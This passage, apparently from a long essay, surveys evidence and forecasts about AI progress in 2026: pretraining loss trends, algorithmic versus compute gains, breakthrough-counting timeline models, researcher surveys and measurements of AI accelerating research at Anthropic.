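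This makes it hard to defend the idea that better prediction is all that matters, but it doesn't show that larger pretraining runs had stopped working. GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, which suggests that a lower loss helped. Since OpenAI's loss hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, those years provide little evidence about what a much lower loss would have done.

Reinforcement learning may also bring only a temporary speed-up. According to a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, which would make sense if they started large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. Around the time of GPT-5, a commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that reinforcement learning was quickly catching up with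 pretraining in scale, and that the extra growth would stop once it did, leaving the trend less than a year ahead of where it would have been. By November 2026, growth in METR's time horizons had not slowed in this way.

The gains also depend on the kind of test. Epoch AI found no speed-up on a measure based on WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such tight limits.

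### The sudden fall in loss in 2026

Pretraining loss began to fall about seven times as fast in February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR and found that the loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year since 2022, but fell at a rate of about 0.156 a year from then on. According to 机器之心, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.732. A model with a loss of 0.91, like GPT-4's, typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and one with a loss of 0.761 gives it about 47%.

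Under Chinchilla's formula, the loss falls more slowly each year even if computing power grows exponentially at a steady rate, because each year's growth removes the same fraction of a smaller remaining error. A sevenfold acceleration therefore needs another explanation.

The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a mundane explanation. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved its problems in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated research all at once, and then used computing power it already had for several larger runs. The timing fits, since Greg Brockman of OpenAI described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. If gw is right, much of the drop is delayed progress, and its speed is weak evidence of what will follow.

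Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact of measurement. The set of test code is small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens. If the company did not correct for longer tokens, which are harder to predict, the figures would understate the progress before 2026 and exaggerate the acceleration. But the change in tokens happened in 2024, so it can't explain why the loss fell so steeply two years later.

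Anthropic's figures offer a partial check, since they come from another company and different data. Its loss fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling before then. This suggests that OpenAI's drop was partly catching up and partly a real speed-up across the industry.

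METR's estimate for OpenAI is also uncertain, ranging from about four times to ten times depending on how the trend is fitted. METR did not find a matching acceleration in two general indexes of ability. On December 5, METR researchers suggested that a model's test results depend both on how well it predicts text and on how well it uses additional tokens to reason. OpenAI's models have differed in the balance between the two, so gains in reasoning could have kept the indexes rising while the loss was flat. The researchers have not yet tested this possible explanation thoroughly.

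### Better algorithms or more computing power

Anthropic's Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model abilities in recent years. According to 机器之心's account of his article, most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable at the time, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also attributes a large part of the recent gains to better algorithms (自由時報, *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, 2026).

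Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ operations to train, so 10²⁶ is roughly 170 times as much. According to the Chinchilla formula, that increase would have cut the reducible error by slightly more than half with the methods of 2022. That reduction alone can't plausibly explain the difference between Chinchilla, which only predicted text, and a model that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Better algorithms let developers reach the same result with less computing. Patel and Han tried to measure where these savings came from between 2019 and 2025. They took the best publicly known training method and the best public collection of text from each year, trained small models on different combinations, and tested the models mostly on easy multiple-choice questions. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models 3.7 times. The two effects were largely independent, so together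 they made training about 44 times as efficient.

Data improved partly through better selection. In 2019, a typical collection contained about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, researchers could draw on the whole web and train another network to predict which pages would improve a model. Patel and Han warn that selection probably matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. They also think better models helped mainly by making huge training runs possible, because they prevented errors such as gradients that grow without limit. Experiments with small models can't measure that benefit.

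Their warning applies to any attempt to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computing power. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts network, which uses only some of its weights for each token, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. If a company adopts this design and also uses much more computing power, the resulting improvement can't be attributed entirely to either change.

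Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies also need it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. A figure for one training run leaves out the many smaller runs that researchers did to work out how to do it.

### What "scale" means when the recipe changes

"Scaling works" can mean that larger runs of the same kind of pretraining produce better models. The record on that claim is mixed, since a reasoning model with a smaller pretraining effort outscored GPT-4.5, and better methods have contributed more than larger runs. It can also mean, as Sutton argues, that general methods able to use a lot of computing power beat methods that rely on human insight into each problem. That claim has held up very well, but it is harder to refute, because almost every advance uses more computing power somewhere and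 a defender can nearly always credit some form of scaling.

Geometry provides a better test because researchers tried both approaches on similar problems. In 2024, Google DeepMind built AlphaGeometry, which combined a language model with a hand-built program that deduces geometric facts by fixed rules. The program alone solved 14 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. With the language model suggesting extra points to add to the diagram, AlphaGeometry solved 25. Belova and colleagues cite it as an example of what explicit concepts can do, and it is the kind of hybrid that Gary Marcus had recommended.

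But in July 2025, a version of Google's general-purpose Gemini solved five of the six problems at that year's Olympiad, including the one in geometry. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language without a geometry program. That program had been a shortcut, much as Sutton's essay would lead one to expect. The proofs of 2026 used hand-built rules again, but in Lean, which checked the models' deductions instead of supplying them. Without that check, nobody could have trusted a proof of 17 million lines.

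In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki argues that modern AI methods mostly make use of the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Raschka similarly says that pretraining provides knowledge, later training gives the model access to it, and the harness lets the model apply it.

This is right about breadth. AlphaGo Zero used reinforcement learning and search without pretraining, and it could only play Go. But later training adds more to skill than this view implies. GPT-4o was pretrained on text about nearly everything, yet o1, whose pretraining loss was almost the same, was far better at mathematics.

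Some of the additions to such systems support the case for deep learning, and others support its critics. Reinforcement learning belongs to deep learning, since it adjusts the weights of the same network to raise a reward. Lean is symbolic AI, and Marcus can fairly count it as support for his view. Search and tools are harder to classify, since current agents learn through training when to use them. The critics were right that learning to predict text would not be enough in practice, but much less right that new inventions were needed, because reinforcement learning, tree search and proof checkers are all older than AlphaGo.

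More computing power helps most where a model can practice more and be scored reliably, as in mathematics, and helps less with the remaining gaps. A company could spend a thousand times as much on training an AI to run cafés, but each real café would still produce only one day of sales data per day. Simulated cafés would be faster, but building them would require knowing how customers respond to a change in the menu. Scale is more useful in robotics, where companies can collect experience from many machines at once.

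## How a list of missing abilities becomes a forecast

In 2018, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told the website TechRepublic that deep learning was "definitely not enough to solve AI". He thought researchers would need "another dozen or half-a-dozen breakthroughs" like it, according to Mind Matters' *Deep Learning won't solve AI*. Other researchers made similar lists, and many concluded that human-level AI was 10 to 100 years away. To turn a number of missing breakthroughs into a number of years, a forecaster also has to assume how quickly breakthroughs arrive.

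### Six breakthroughs or twelve

The simplest assumption is that breakthroughs arrive one after another at a steady average rate. If n are missing and they arrive T years apart on average, the average wait for the last one is n × T years. Six breakthroughs two years apart would take 12 years, and twelve breakthroughs eight years apart would take 96. This is only an illustration, and Hassabis gave no interval, but it roughly reproduces the range of 10 to 100 years.

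The longer wait is eight times the shorter one. Hassabis's uncertainty about the number of breakthroughs accounts for a factor of two, and the assumed interval between them accounts for a factor of four. Random variation in their timing matters less. If breakthroughs arrive at random times, the six have an 80% chance of taking between 6 and 19 years, and the twelve have an 80% chance of taking between 63 and 133 years.

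History doesn't give a clear interval between breakthroughs, because people disagree about what counts as one. In 2018, someone could have listed the ImageNet network of 2012, DQN in 2015, AlphaGo in 2016 and the transformer in 2017, four breakthroughs in about six years. Someone stricter could have counted none, because all four rely on back-propagation, which researchers already used in the 1980s.

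The wait also changes a great deal if breakthroughs don't arrive one at a time at a steady rate.

| Assumption | Six breakthroughs, T = 2 years | Twelve breakthroughs, T = 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| They arrive one after another | 12 years | 96 years |
| Only a third of them turn out to be necessary | 4 years | 32 years |
| Separate teams look for all of them at once | 5 years | 25 years |
| Each takes 20% less time than the one before | 7 years | 37 years |
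| Each takes 20% more time than the one before | 20 years | 317 years |

If a separate team works on each missing breakthrough and each team takes time T on average, the average wait for the slowest team is T × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), where n is the number of teams. That is 2.45 × T for six teams and 3.10 × T for twelve, so doubling the number of missing breakthroughs adds less than T to the average wait.

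If each breakthrough makes the next one easier, the number of breakthroughs matters even less. With a first wait of eight years and each later wait 20% shorter, 12 breakthroughs take 37 years and 24 take 40. AI that helps with AI research could have this effect. But the remaining problems may also be the hardest, as in the last row.

Hassabis's predicted dates for human-level AI changed much faster than his list of missing abilities shrank. In May 2023 he said it could be "just a few years" away (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*). In a January 2025 interview he still listed reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory and the ability to invent scientific hypotheses as missing, but said AGI was probably three to five years away. The list and the forecast conflict only if the missing abilities have to be developed one at a time at the old pace.

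### What researchers expected between 2016 and 2023

Most researchers who gave dates in those years relied on judgment rather than calculation. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Their combined answers, published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" within 45 years, or by 2061. The survey defined this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

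They asked other respondents about "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The answer was 122 years.

The answers to these nearly identical questions were 77 years apart. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better than people can presumably do every occupation. One likely reason for the gap is that people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher. It is easy to think of reasons a machine could not replace a surgeon, whereas "every task" brings no particular difficulty to mind. Some respondents may also have felt that a job is more than its tasks, because somebody has to decide which tasks to do.

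Sarma and colleagues say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a delay, but the survey respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues also report that rewording a question about the same milestone can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. For example, researchers can ask for the year in which the chance reaches 50%, or for the chance by a given year. In the 2016 survey, respondents from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years and those from North America in 74.

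For *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Martin Ford interviewed 23 well-known figures in AI and asked when there would be at least a 50% chance of AGI. Eighteen answered, all anonymously except the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who said 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said 2200. The average was 2099, and 14 of the 18 dates were between 11 and 100 years away. "Ten to a hundred years" was therefore a fair summary of their views, but such a wide range also shows how little they agreed.

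Grace and colleagues ran a larger survey in 2023, with 2,778 respondents. The median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour. In a survey one year earlier, before ChatGPT came out, the dates were 2060 and 2164. Both had moved earlier, by 13 and 48 years, but they were still 69 years apart.

A large revision to a forecast can be a sensible response to surprising news, but a group that keeps revising in the same direction has probably been reacting too slowly. A good forecaster should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier. Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates.

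### Predictions that have come due

Forecasts that place AGI far in the future are hard to check, but in 2016 Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would be able to do individual tasks. Some of those predicted dates have passed, and AI has reached some of the later milestones sooner than predicted.

| Task | Median forecast in 2016 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee | 2022 | Not achieved at human speed |
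| Write simple programs, such as one that sorts a list | 2024 | Achieved by about 2022 |
| Write a high-school essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | Achieved by about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students | 2050 | Achieved in 2025, when a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on a paper where the best human score was 90 |
| Prove new theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, including choosing what to prove | About 2060 | Models proved such theorems in 2026, though people usually chose the problems |

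The respondents got the order wrong as well as the dates. They expected machines to fold laundry nearly 40 years before doing mathematical research. In Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind predicts that robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027. A forecaster in 2016 who ranked the missing abilities from easy to hard would have wrongly expected laundry folding to come first.

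Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. By mid-2026, according to Wiblin, Anthropic put Claude's share of the company's merged code at 80%. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research during 2027 and becoming superintelligent. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's writers, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

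Predictions based on missing abilities have failed quickly too. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected that making them work would take another decade. Two months later, he wrote that agents were transforming his profession. His estimate may still be right for other kinds of work, since programming suits agents unusually well. In July 2026, Wiblin was a little surprised that models had not achieved more in mathematics, and two months later OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof.

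Grace and colleagues' respondents had also given a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive within nine years. It had not arrived by 2025, but that is weak evidence of how good the forecast was, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

### The forecasts of 2026

Recent forecasters often avoid the term AGI and name a more specific milestone. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, uses two in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026). The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", which arrives when a company would rather have its research done by AIs alone than by a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second is an AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks.

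The table also includes the forecasting group Sentinel. Nextgov/FCW reported the group's change of date in *"I was seriously wrong"* (2026). The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
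| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% chance before 2029 |
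| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Panel of superforecasters | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047 |
| Panel of experts | The same | Median of 2050 |

The definitions explain only part of the spread. The panel's milestone is in some ways easier than Patel's, since it requires matching a 90th-percentile professional rather than the best in the field, yet the panel's dates are almost 20 years later. Timing explains some of this gap, because the panel answered in April and May 2026, before most of the year's mathematical results. The panel's dates assume that the milestone comes this century, and would be later if they included the chance that it doesn't.

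The AI Futures Project revised its forecast several times during the year. It was forecasting when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it had hardly changed again. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that METR's time horizons were a weak basis for such a date, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

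In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive model had put the chance of so large an effect by then below 4%. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress.

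In 2025, after reasoning models had begun to solve his grid puzzles, Chollet told Patel that he had cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 later removed one of the clearest remaining signs of a gap between AI and humans, but ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, did not declare that AGI had arrived.

Patel's change is the most revealing, because he had been a leading advocate of the view that models need to learn on the job. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He still argues, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), that missing learning abilities make current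 models less productive.

The role of the list has changed. If AI can do AI research, people only need to build a system good enough at research to find the remaining breakthroughs. Kokotajlo says much the same in his discussion with Erdil, where he expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once AI has automated research. On this view, n in the counting model includes only the few breakthroughs needed to automate research, and the others follow much sooner than they otherwise would.

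### Is AI research like mathematics?

Patel bases much of his argument on a comparison with mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by 2026 they were settling famous conjectures. Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence that models can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians want to understand, whereas an AI company mainly wants a method that improves its models, even if nobody can explain why it works.

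His example is the transformer. By the time researchers published it in 2017, others had already found that attention, its central mechanism, passes information across long sequences. According to Patel, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If many advances combine known ideas, a system that can draw on every paper and keep trying combinations should find a lot of them. TasteVal's best model, for example, outdid human experts without inventing any new component.

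This is a good reason to expect AI to help with research, but AI experiments are harder to check than proofs. To find out whether a training method works, a company has to train a model, which requires expensive chips and gives noisy results. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one.

### What Anthropic's figures show

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI. It uses a scale, devised by Epoch AI, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One level below full autonomy, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

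IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

To get these figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, chat messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. Both copies may share errors, such as overrating Claude's contribution. Anthropic's staff could check for this by rating a random sample of the tasks.

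Claude's share of the work does not translate directly into faster progress. Suppose Claude instantly did the 26% of the work that it leads, doubled people's speed on another 64% and made no difference to the remaining 10%. The work would take 0 + 32 + 10 = 42% as long, so researchers would get 2.4 times as much done. But progress also depends on computing power for experiments. If progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power, and computing power stays the same, it speeds up by a factor of √2.4, or about 1.5. To reach the AI Futures Project's 1.7 through labour alone, researchers would have to get 2.9 times as much done.

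The growth in Anthropic's code output is even harder to interpret. According to Wiblin, each member of staff was shipping eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to work out what this implies for research. If coding once took half of researchers' time, and each piece of code still needed as much other work, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise therefore means either that the other work was less of a bottleneck or that the average piece of code is now less valuable. One commenter on Kwa's analysis says that faster coding lets a team test more product ideas, but that the proportion of good ones has stayed about the same.

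### METR's visit to Anthropic

A small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 trying to measure how fast AI was progressing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team examined test results for released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

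This is the strongest evidence so far that the feedback loop has begun, but the size of the speed-up is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the test scores, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

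The result goes against an earlier reading of the data. When Claude Mythos Preview came out in April, it seemed to bring six months of progress in three. Wiblin noticed that the pace then returned to normal for two months, although Anthropic's staff were already using the model in their research. He suspected that Mythos was simply a much larger model and that its size had caused a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this explanation still fits the public models alone, but not once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

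Extrapolation makes the uncertainty much larger. In August, the AI Futures Project proposed taking the speed-up that AI gives programmers, subtracting 1 and assuming that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. The same arithmetic can be applied to overall progress. In one version of the group's model, AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. The extra speed grew from 0.2 to 0.7, a factor of 3.5 in six months. If it grew at that rate for another year, progress would be almost ten times as fast as without AI. But METR's lower estimate of 1.4, with 80% of the speed-up due to AI, implies a factor of about 1.3 in November. The same calculation gives a factor of only 1.7 a year later.

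The share of research that Claude leads is no easier to extrapolate. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 90% around the end of 2027. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, and one drawn through the same two points reaches 90% in February 2027. The share of fully autonomous work, which matters most for a superhuman AI researcher, was still zero.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", roughly twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report. The AI Futures Project calls the same report its biggest single reason for shortening its forecast, and Patel also cites it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate studies would be, because all three rely partly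 on one investigation of one company.

### Why the wait could still be long

Erdil accepts that AI helps with research, but doubts that better software can keep speeding up progress while the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. He puts the chance that it will do so over the next three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. If Anthropic replaced its whole staff with AI, the new researchers would still have to share the same chips for their experiments. Wiblin thinks the pace of progress might only double, though it might also increase 10 or 20 times.

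Much better tools have had little effect on overall progress before. An AI researcher told Wiblin that some work that took a year during a PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, largely thanks to shared code. Yet the researcher said better tools had only kept progress roughly constant over that decade, because the remaining problems were harder. Anthropic's research team also grew from tens of people to thousands without a similar rise in the speed of its research. But this precedent may not hold for AI systems that do research, because they might be able to choose experiments, which code libraries don't do.

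The supply of chips may become a tighter limit around 2030. Wiblin says the world's AI computing power has been tripling every year, while the number of machines that print the most advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. AI companies have made up part of the difference by diverting chips and memory from phones, games and ordinary computers. Once they use most of the supply, there will be little left to divert, and their computing power will have to grow more slowly unless chips or factories improve faster.

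It is also unclear which abilities automated research requires. Merely competent AI might be enough if companies can run huge numbers of fast copies. But if progress depends on rare insights from the best few researchers, AI could keep getting better at programming for years and still need people. Wiblin thinks nobody has made much progress on this question. He shortened his forecast by about a year in 2026 and finds full automation of AI research plausible in 2028, but still sees a real chance that it will take until the mid-2030s.

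Even a superhuman AI researcher would not immediately give AI every other ability. It could invent a better method for learning from experience and test it in simulations within days, but a system learning in a real café would still gain only one day of experience per day. Robots would also have to be built, and hospitals would want to see how the robots treat patients before relying on them. These delays are one way to reconcile the early arrival of superhuman AI research with Erdil's median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

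People might also choose to slow AI development. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in its forecast dates, though it wants one because it thinks companies are not on track to make such systems safe. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, assuming nobody slows down. If governments or companies slowed down because of such forecasts, superintelligence could arrive much later even if the forecasters were right about the technology.
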